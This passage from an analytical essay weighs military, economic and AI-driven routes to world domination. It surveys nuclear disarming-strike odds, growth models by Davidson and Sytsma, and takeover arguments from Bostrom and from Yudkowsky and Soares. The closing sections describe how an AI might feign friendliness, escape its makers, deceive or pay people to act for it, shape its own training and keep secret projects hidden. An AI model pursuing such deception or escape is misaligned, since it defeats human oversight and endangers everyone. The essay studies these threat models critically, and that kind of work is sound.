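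Some attackers might accept a retaliatory strike. A dictator with a good shelter might care little about the population. One reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an AI acting for itself could restore destroyed copies from backups, and might accept losing 99 percent of its side if the other side lost everything. The AI would still need power stations and chip factories that survived the war.

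### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, and on average two weapons survive.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average number that survive |
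|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% | 10 |
| 99% | 13% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.95% | 90% | 0.1 |

To have a 90 percent chance of complete success, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.95 percent against each weapon, or one failure in 1,900 attempts. Raising that rate from 95 to 99 percent would be an impressive technical achievement, but the attacker would still probably lose a city.

Missile defence makes these requirements less extreme, which is why Pimpale considers it essential to the plan. If the attack destroys 95 percent of the weapons and the defence stops 99 percent of the rest, each weapon has a 0.05 percent chance of getting through, and the chance that none does is again 90 percent. Neither the attack nor the defence has to be nearly perfect alone, but the defence has to be far better than any that exists.

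The calculation treats each weapon as a single warhead, but a surviving submarine can launch many. If it launched 100 warheads and the defence had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the defence would have a 37 percent chance of stopping them all.

### When attempts succeed or fail together

Real attempts to destroy the weapons would not be independent, because the same satellites would guide many of the attacker's missiles, and the defender's weapons might use the same radios or software. The 13 percent figure, which sceptics often rely on, assumes independence. In every row below, each weapon has the same average chance of being destroyed, about 99 percent.

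| How the attempts are linked | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average number that survive when the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 13% | 2 |
| The attacker knows of a flaw that all the weapons share, and there is an 80% chance the defender hasn't fixed it | 78% | 9 |
| One fault has a 1% chance of ruining the whole attack, and otherwise every attempt succeeds | 99% | 200 |

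In the second row, each attempt has a 99.99 percent chance of success if the flaw is still there and a 95 percent chance if it isn't. The shared flaw makes complete success six times as likely as with independent attempts. It also makes failure worse, because the attacker then faces about nine surviving weapons instead of two.

A high average success rate therefore doesn't show whether a disarming strike would work. The attacker also needs to know what could make many attempts fail at once, which is very hard to learn without a full rehearsal. It can test a missile against a dummy silo, but not the whole attack on the real target. As Fearon points out, thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, with no good way to estimate the odds.

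A failure that affects every attempt at once can also limit an otherwise excellent plan. Suppose each attempt has a 99.95 percent chance of success, and the chance that all of them succeed is 90 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the victim discovers the plan and disperses its forces, the overall chance of success falls to 81 percent. Even if every weapon worked perfectly, the plan's chance could not exceed 90 percent.

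Having different kinds of weapons protects a defender better than building 200 more missiles that run the same software and share its flaws. If submarines, trucks and silos each have a separate flaw that an attacker has an 80 percent chance of exploiting, the attacker's chance of exploiting all three is 51 percent. AI could weaken this protection by finding many flaws at once, or strengthen it by helping the defender find them first.

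### How sure an attacker would have to be

Most leaders would want much better odds than these. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* gives the example of a strike that destroys 95 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal. Of China's 600 warheads, 30 would survive, enough to devastate many American cities. The attacker may also face its victim's allies. If China attacked the United States, for example, it might also have to fight Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons and treaty commitments to the United States.

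A leader who expects to lose everything by waiting may attack at worse odds than they would otherwise accept. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make countries quick to fire in a crisis. A government that thinks its missiles will soon be useless might launch at the first sign of an attack, or let a machine decide whether to launch.

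The leader might also win without attacking. If it openly built the satellites and interceptors, a rival might give in once it believed that retaliation would fail. Pimpale considers this safer than a surprise strike but acknowledges that it gives the rival time to respond. He estimates that the leader would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. In that time a rival could build more missiles, keep more submarines at sea or sabotage the leader's AI projects. Pimpale expects the leader to overcome these countermeasures with its better AI. Fearon disagrees because the defender has many cheap options.

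The outcome probably depends on the defender. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its deterrent might eventually become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers are more vulnerable still. On this view, nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, which is only useful if it can build or obtain advanced AI.

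That ranking is reasonable, but world domination would require success against China, the hardest case. The military route looks most plausible if one country gets many years ahead, hides the size of its lead, and faces rivals that haven't yet changed their forces. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to defend itself, whichever country is ahead, by becoming more resilient and learning to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

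### From military victory to political control

A country can win a war without gaining control over how the loser is governed. The Gulf War coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army in 1991 but left Saddam Hussein in power. The United States removed the Taliban government in Afghanistan in 2001 and overthrew Saddam in 2003, but failed to establish the kind of government it wanted in either country. Weisiger points out that it did not fail for lack of military strength. AI might make the problem worse, because people who suspect that every friendly message is machine-made propaganda may become more determined to resist.

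One reply is that the United States depended on soldiers, who are expensive, get killed and want to go home. If an occupier needs 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, a country of 40 million people would require 800,000. If machines did nine-tenths of the work, 80,000 would be enough, and the occupier could stay for decades while losing few of its own people.

Aschenbrenner describes a dictator using millions of robot police, constant surveillance and nearly perfect lie detection to control the dictator's own population, which is already subject to the regime's laws and listed in its records. Occupying a foreign country would be harder at first, because the machines would face sabotage and the occupier would know less about the people there. But AI could translate every conversation and learn quickly, so these difficulties might not last.

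Automated occupation would probably make open revolt easier to prevent. It would do less to make engineers work well or officials tell the truth, which an occupier would need if it wanted a productive country. How much this matters depends on the occupier's aims. The United States wanted stable, friendly governments in Iraq and Afghanistan, and accepted some limits on how much violence it would use to get them. A winner that only wanted to stop its rivals from building advanced AI could concentrate on chip factories, power stations and large data centres. That would take far fewer machines, although hidden laboratories would still be a problem.

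## Testing the economic route

A country that could never safely attack its rivals might still outgrow them until they no longer mattered. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could do this without acting aggressively towards anyone. His conclusions are tentative, and he sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

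If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, the one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. Davidson's argument therefore depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets bigger, which would let the larger economy extend its lead. At present a country can turn its output into more machines but not into more workers, so a shortage of workers limits what the extra machines can add. If AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, a country could also turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, and so on.

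### Growth that speeds up with size

Davidson illustrates this kind of growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the economy's starting size and t is the time in years. The growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times the economy's current size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose two economies have sizes 2 and 1, and k is 0.025 per year.

| Year | Leader's size | Leader's growth rate | Follower's size | Ratio |
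|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5% a year | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 10% a year | 1.33 | 3 |
| 15 | 8 | 20% a year | 1.6 | 5 |
| 19 | 40 | 100% a year | 1.9 | 21 |

The equation makes the leader infinitely large in year 20. No real economy could grow that large, so a shortage of energy, materials or land would have to slow the leader at some point. The follower is on the same curve 20 years behind, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars on a ramp. If the leader stops at some limit, the follower reaches it 20 years later, unless the leader has used that time to stop the follower.

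The lead becomes overwhelming only if growth gets very fast. In another of Davidson's examples, the leader starts 50 percent larger than the follower. At 3 percent annual growth, that puts it 14 years ahead. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader becomes 128 times as large as the follower.

### Why a bloc needs more than half

In the equation, each economy grows independently, but countries that trade grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the others would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

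He thinks AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States just over 70 percent of world output. The same rise would give China two-thirds. The comparison is generous, because Britain's rise took 400 years and other countries still produced 92 percent of world output at the end of it.

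A group of allies could start with a majority of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent. But they would lose that majority if any one of them left, and a bare majority gives little advantage unless growth becomes extraordinarily fast. The table applies Davidson's equation to a leader whose output starts out growing at 3 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years.

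| Leader's starting share of world output | Speed-up in its growth before it is 10 times as large as the rest | Time its output then takes to double |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 220 times | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 18 times | 15 months |
| 70% | 7 times | 3.4 years |

A bloc would also have to manage without the countries it leaves behind, and no country makes everything a modern economy needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about machines for printing chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and it would soon recover with output doubling every year or faster. It could also separate gradually, or threaten to leave to get trade terms that preserve its lead.

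This answer assumes that both sides lose equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world loses half. Each side is then left with 20 percent of the original world output, and the leader no longer has a majority. Which side suffers more depends on who makes the parts that are hardest to replace.

### Stopping others from copying

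Davidson considers diffusion, the spread of technology to rivals, the most convincing objection, since copying helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. AI companies also copy each other. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, even a graph of how the model improved with more computing power made the method easier to reproduce. Rivals can also steal or distill models, and they can buy robots and chips and take them apart.

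Davidson also expects the leader's own companies to spread its technology. AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of those are abroad. American AI would therefore teach German workers to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. If several American AI companies competed for this business, the German firms might keep most of the gains. The American government could ban such sales, but that would make America poorer in the short term, and Chinese companies might take the business instead.

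Kokotajlo replied that human delays would make it harder to copy products as well as secrets. Engineers elsewhere may still need months to dissect a new product, and in a fast enough economy the product will be obsolete by then. Spying would also become harder, because a data centre full of AI researchers has no employees to recruit. Davidson answered that the other countries would have AI to help them copy. Kokotajlo responded that AI six months behind the leader's would be far too slow at it. Davidson accepted that this could be true during a very rapid improvement in software, but pointed out that followers would get similar AI once that improvement slowed.

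Their disagreement is therefore largely about how fast robots and machines can multiply. If a leader's stock of them doubles every year, it grows by 41 percent in the six months before rivals have equally good AI. If the stock doubles every month, it grows 64-fold. Kokotajlo thinks even a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson has estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, and expects it to fall later. Nobody has yet built an industry of self-copying robots that could settle the question.

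### Holding a winning bloc together

Davidson also considers whether a bloc that leaves others behind might later split in the same way, with just over half of it outgrowing the rest. Members who foresee this have reason not to leave the others behind, as in Bostrom's example of a group that seizes power and then divides.

Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The second answer is stronger. In the bloc of allies above, the United States produces almost half the output, so it would need only one small partner to leave the others behind. European governments would have reason to want guarantees before helping to build such a bloc.

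After weighing these objections, Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world if it had over half of world output and made a determined, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in one country might also try to block diffusion. He is unsure whether diffusion would still keep the leader below 90 percent of world output.

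A looser American-led bloc already exists. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, describes Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members range from Japan, which makes chip equipment, to Qatar, which invests in data centres. The Council notes that members' economies have grown by an average of 2.5 percent since ChatGPT's release, compared with 1.1 percent in the G7 group of rich countries. That is poor evidence of an AI advantage, since the members differ from the G7 in many other ways. The report also praises technology exports, the opposite of what Davidson's strategy would require.

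### Energy from space, and a single company

A temporary economic lead could become permanent if the leader claimed resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have an economy no rival could match. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of these resources. Even if it couldn't increase its share this way, a country could use space to preserve dominance it already had. A leader with 90 percent of world output would normally lose its advantage when its technology reached a limit and others caught up. But if it had already taken 90 percent of the solar system's energy, they could no longer catch up.

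This argument assumes that nobody stops the leader while it builds. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also forbids countries from claiming territory in space, so the leader would give up one attraction of the economic route, which is that the leader can follow it without breaking international rules.

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). He puts the world total at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival matched its AI would have to double its capital every month, which would give it $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital took a year to double, it would have less than $2 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion.

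Davidson considers this unlikely but surprisingly plausible. A company can coordinate better than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that help its rivals. But it would need suppliers such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the next AI company. Its own government would also see a private firm acquiring the industrial base for an army, and would have strong reason to intervene.

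### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson's equation has a single quantity, output, and assumes that growth accelerates. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks when a head start would widen at all. His model for RAND tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI technology, how widely they deploy it, how much computing hardware they have, and sometimes their other capital. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much.

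When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has faded, two equations determine what happens:

Yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

Yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

β measures how much a country learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use. Both widen the gaps between the leader and the follower. λx and λz are usually negative, which narrows the gaps. λx reflects diffusion, as the follower copies the leader's technology, and λz reflects saturation, as the leader runs out of new places to use AI.

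Whether the gaps grow or shrink depends on the parameters. For example, λx could be −0.15, λz −0.2, and β and ρ both 0.2. If the deployment gap is held at 1, learning adds 0.2 a year to the technology gap and diffusion removes 15 percent of it a year, so the technology gap settles at 0.2 / 0.15, or 1.33. That adds 0.2 × 1.33, or 0.27 a year, to the deployment gap, while saturation removes only 0.2. Once it is no longer held at 1, the deployment gap therefore grows, which widens the technology gap. If β is only 0.1, the technology gap settles at 0.67 and adds 0.13 a year to the deployment gap. Saturation removes more than that, so both gaps shrink.

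In general, the gaps widen if βρ is greater than λxλz. In the example, λxλz is 0.03, and βρ is 0.04 in the diverging case and 0.02 in the converging case. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It can give a leader a lasting advantage even if the leader's technology constantly leaks to others and AI never speeds up its own development.

But divergence can be very slow. With β and ρ at 0.2, the gaps eventually grow by about 2.7 percent a year. A leader twice as rich as its follower would need some 70 years to become 100 times as rich. In the converging case, gaps take 22 years to halve. A lead that is temporary in the model could therefore last for decades, while a self-reinforcing one might hardly grow within a politician's career.

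Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion as a positive λx, which makes a technology gap widen on its own. Diffusion then no longer closes the gap, and the outcome can be far more dramatic.

### When hardware is scarce

Sytsma finds that shortages of chips, electricity or data centres can protect the leader, although they may also protect the follower by stopping the leader from using its AI everywhere. When hardware is the limit, a country learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run, so the gap in hardware matters instead of the gap in deployment. If the leader spends its higher income on more hardware, it learns faster, its income rises further, and it can buy still more.

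This loop widens the gaps if βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ). Here μ measures how strongly an income gap feeds investment in hardware, and λh, which is negative, is the rate at which a hardware gap closes by itself. Suppose λx is −0.15, λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.05, which makes the right-hand side 0.0225. If β is 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.025 and the gaps widen, but if β is 0.4, it is 0.02 and they close.

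Slow investment in ordinary capital delays the effect on incomes, which gives the follower longer to respond, but it doesn't change which of these outcomes occurs when hardware is plentiful.

### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the true values of these numbers, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. Each run covered 20 years, and Sytsma recorded whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio, the leader's income must grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's each year. If such a leader put a tenth of its income into hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten.

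The leader reached the hundredfold gap in 2,024 runs, or 51 percent. That share ranged from 39 percent with a three-month head start and slow capital to 62 percent with a two-year head start and fast capital. The gaps were closing in about 21 percent of runs. In the remaining 28 percent, they were widening but had not reached the threshold, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

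An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold runs, or 96 percent. Those runs took about ten years on average to reach the threshold. The hardware loop produced another 80, which generally took longer. The development flywheel produced only 2, because a leader that deployed AI widely usually ran short of hardware and moved into the hardware loop.

The 51 percent share of runs that reached the hundredfold gap depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, so it should not be read as the probability that the first country with AGI will become 100 times as rich as its rival. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the runs assumed self-reinforcing AI progress from the start. Roughly 78 percent of those runs reached the gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Giving self-reinforcing progress a 20 percent chance, and keeping everything else the same,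 would lower the overall share to about 20 percent.

The upper limit for λx is also questionable. Sytsma assumes that automation makes the leader's software research four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of its technology, and that a quarter of the gain survives diffusion. This adds about 0.5 a year to the technology gap. But λx multiplies the gap in the model, so a value of 0.5 adds 0.5 a year when the gap is 1 and 2 a year when the gap is 4, which is four times what the calculation supports. An intelligence explosion might keep raising the speed of research, which would justify the larger increase, but that would need separate evidence. Sytsma draws β and ρ from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that no evidence exists for either.

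### How much a follower could do about it

Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower responded once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and its building of hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it limits how widely the leader's AI spreads in other countries, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred within the 20 years.

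| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When AI progress reinforced itself, acting earlier helped. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it started early, but its success rate fell quickly as the gap widened. When it started at a fivefold gap and failed, it delayed the outcome by little more than a year on average.

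Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response matters more than its strength. His results support this for an intelligence explosion but less clearly for the slower routes. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early start times, while moving from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate. These success rates come from only about 80 runs. Sytsma's model also leaves out how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would get control of the leader's chips. The country could do so only if it or a friendly country made something the leader couldn't replace.

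### What perfect substitution assumes

In the main version of Sytsma's model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. It can do every job a person can, and the millionth AI worker adds as much as the first. Sytsma lets each unit of AI labour produce between 1 and 16 times as much as a person, partly because a machine can work 168 hours a week instead of 40. He also assumes that AI obeys its operators, so the leader can't lose its advantage by losing control of its AI.

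An appendix relaxes the assumption that AI can perfectly substitute for human labour, and a decisive economic advantage remains possible in the resulting model. But the model still assumes that enough AI can make up for any shortage of human labour, which economists who expect only modest growth usually doubt.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit the total. A hospital with unlimited free software still needs someone to calm a patient with dementia at night. How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

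(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Office work and other mental labour might account for a third of the American economy. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth if σ were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Output would rise by half if σ were 0.5 and more than triple if it were 0.75. If σ were 1 or more, output would become infinite, because no task would be essential.

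This limits the gap between countries too. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in 95 percent of the economy multiplies output by about 3.6. A leader that achieved this would be about 3.6 times as rich as a follower that started equally rich and automated nothing more. That would be an enormous advantage, but far less than a hundredfold gap. As long as some tasks still needed people, the follower's workers would also have something valuable to sell to the leader.

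### Bottlenecks that last, and bottlenecks that don't

Over time AI may remove one weak link after another, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate two possible futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, American incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than on the existing trend. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the tasks.

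The second simulation shows that weak links can delay an explosion without preventing it. The first simulation is less reliable than its precise figures suggest. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a method they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines' and people's annual rates of improvement falls from at least 3.6 percentage points to at least 0.1.

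Other economists disagree about which links will remain bottlenecks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking as the last one, because people still have to verify the work even if AI does 99 percent of it. That limit is partly a choice, since a government in a hurry could check less. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions whether a million AI researchers would speed up science in proportion to their number, because they can't split every problem into parts to work on simultaneously. It still expects automated research to produce an explosion eventually.

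On the other side, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that progress in one field of research speeds up others and that higher output funds more research. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research with only 5 percent automation elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, so the disagreement is partly about how fast it will spread.

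Trammell and Korinek, who review this literature, conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Automating research alone might not be enough. The distinction matters because AI's greatest successes so far are in mathematics and software, and its effect on physical production is much smaller. Even within AI companies, engineering has sped up much more than overall progress has, as we would expect if the weak-links view is right.

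Weak links also make a rich country vulnerable. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that damage to a single essential link, such as an attack on the financial system, can be very costly. A follower that could never match the leader's output might still be able to disrupt it.

### What most economists expect

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists predicted that the American economy would be growing by about 2.5 percent a year in 2050. They gave a 14 percent chance that AI would progress very rapidly by 2030, to the point where it could run businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Even in that case, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. They cited slow adoption, shortages of energy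 and chips, and the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity.

If a leading country's economy grew by 3.5 percent a year for 25 years and a follower's grew by 2.5 percent, the leader's economy would become only 27 percent larger relative to the follower's. If the leader grew by 7 percent a year instead, its relative size would almost triple. On these forecasts, no country would come close to a hundredfold gap by 2050.

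The economists' caution has a good historical basis, but their forecast for the rapid-progress scenario is hard to reconcile with the world that scenario describes. If robots can do nearly all industrial work faster than people, they can presumably build more robots, and Trammell and Korinek expect growth to rise dramatically under that condition. The survey also closed in February 2026, before most of the year's acceleration in AI. The Council of Economic Advisers collected estimates that AI will raise GDP by between about 1 percent and more than 45 percent, but left full automation out of its own analysis because the results would be so different.

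Many of these studies forecast growth for the world or for one country, which doesn't show whether anyone would become dominant. If AI tripled every country's output, their relative sizes would stay the same. The economic route needs growth that is both very fast and very unequal, but the conditions that favor one work against the other. A leader grows fastest by selling its AI to everyone and using their factories, but this trade also helps its rivals grow, so the leader has to refuse it to stay ahead.

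### From a larger economy to control

Even a leader that outgrew everyone would have to turn its wealth into power over them. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can compel others. Sam Winter-Levy objected to Davidson that nuclear weapons would still protect a poorer rival, as they protect North Korea from the United States, whose economy is about 1,000 times as large.

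Davidson replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead that could eventually overcome those weapons. Wealth would also make defences more affordable. In the earlier example, stopping each $1 million missile from orbit costs $160 million. A leader 100 times as rich as the follower could keep up by spending 1.6 times as large a share of its income on defence as the follower spends on missiles. But the leader would first have to get through the years before it was that rich, when its rivals could see what was coming and were still strong enough to object.

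## Testing the route in which an AI or a small group acts alone

An AI acting for itself, or a few conspirators with an obedient AI, would start without most of a state's resources. They would have to take what they lacked before its owners could stop them, or get those owners to hand it over.

### Bostrom's six abilities

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take over the world, and calls them superpowers. The first two columns of the table follow the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, and the third gives an obstacle each ability would face.

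| Ability | Use in a takeover | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Becoming better at everything else | The makers own the computers and can switch them off |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Opponents adapt, or choose at random |
| Persuasion | Escaping control and winning supporters | People can consult other AIs, or refuse to listen |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Defenders may repair the flaws first |
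| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport | Experiments and factories take time and materials |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | The AI's owners normally keep what it earns |

An AI would not need all six at the start, because one that was very good at AI research could give itself better social skills. Bostrom's scenario has four phases. Researchers build an AI that becomes steadily more useful for improving itself. The AI then takes over that work, which sets off an intelligence explosion. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping from its makers if necessary. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that they can't resist.

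Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, including everyone else's AI. An AI that could out-hack all the world's security teams and their AI systems together could steal a great deal. But everything on record so far falls far short of this standard, including the attack on HAWK, which one model found and the designers dealt with in a day.

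Some of these abilities also produce gains that other people can cancel. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried about an AI that made trillions of dollars just by trading shares. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets rather than allow that. The reply is convincing for an AI that gets rich in public, since a bank balance has value only while banks honour it. Control of a computer or a robot is harder to cancel, because someone has to take back the machine.

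Bostrom introduces the list by arguing that humans dominate other animals because of a fairly small improvement in mental ability. Ernest Davis objects that much larger increases in brain size earlier in evolution brought no comparable power. We also learn little from the comparison with other animals if human power comes mainly from shared knowledge, as Grace's example of Alice and Bob suggests.

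### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising modern case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called "We'd Lose". They argue that we can expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing what weapon it would use, just as a chess player can expect to lose to a far stronger opponent without being able to predict the moves. They also argue that being confined to a computer would not stop it, because it could get people to act for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, they call trying to counter, contain or even keep up with such a system "a dicey affair".

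The chess comparison explains why a critic can't refute the argument by blocking one plan. But chess players start with equal pieces, and a world champion with only a king can't beat even a beginner. An AI that starts with a few rented servers is closer to that position than to an even game, so the argument depends on how much the AI could acquire before anyone noticed.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their case with a fictional AI called Sable. It reasons in long strings of numbers instead of words, thinks as a single mind across hundreds of thousands of chips, and subtly influences its own training. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why a retelling uses an AI more like today's models, one that reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. AI in Context thinks the danger doesn't depend on major breakthroughs in AI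 design. That seems right, but the change also gives people more chances to discover the plot, since they can read the AI's written reasoning and the messages its copies send one another.

### Inventing a way to do without people

Both Sable and Bostrom's AI would at first need people to run laboratories, factories and power stations. Some proponents expect a superintelligence to escape this dependence by inventing technology such as microscopic machines that copy themselves and build whatever the AI wants. Living cells show that tiny self-copying machines are possible, though cells don't make computer chips.

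Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes a way to make such claims testable. A forecaster should define one technology precisely, state the AI's abilities and equipment, and then estimate how long it would need. Suppose developing a self-copying machine takes 40 rounds of experiments, each depending on the result of the last, and a human team spends six weeks planning each round and two weeks running it.

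| Who does the work | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 40 | 6 years |
| AI that plans 100 times as fast | 40 | 19 months |
| The same AI, with simulations replacing three-quarters of the rounds | 10 | 5 months |
| The same AI and simulations, with each experiment taking two days | 10 | 24 days |

Faster thinking alone saves more than four years but can't bring the total below the 80 weeks the experiments take. To get from years to weeks, the AI also has to make most experiments unnecessary and the rest much shorter.

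Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to do this, because it would learn far more from each result and calculate much of what people have to test. Protein research gives this view some support. Biologists spent decades working out protein shapes in laboratories, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict most proteins' shapes from their chemical sequences. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 shapes that biologists had already worked out. Nobody has a similar collection of results for a kind of machine that has never existed, so an AI might have to produce those results by experiment.

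The experiments would also need a laboratory, supplies and, until robots can do the work, people. Each of these could expose a secret project. If the chance that a technician, supplier or auditor reports the project is 5 percent each month, it has a 38 percent chance of staying secret for 19 months and a 77 percent chance of staying secret for five months.

Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about this possibility in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory work that leads to small, partly biological machines, and thinks it is hard to show that this is very unlikely. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find something, but thinks it might take decades. Neither has direct evidence, and the mathematical successes of 2026 don't provide any, since a proof requires no experiments. A reasonable forecaster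 should take the possibility seriously but not assume by default that it would take only weeks or months.

### RAND's attempt to describe human extinction

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to test whether AI could kill everyone with means that people already understand. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to or how likely it was to do so.

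They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, radiation and nuclear winter would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out.

The team judged disease a plausible threat but extremely hard to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995 percent. An AI would therefore have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, after most of society had collapsed. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but did not rule it out, according to the full RAND report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could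 wipe out humanity* (2025).

The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Somebody would have to produce them on a huge scale while evading international monitoring. RAND called this a true extinction threat but was unclear how AI would be instrumental.

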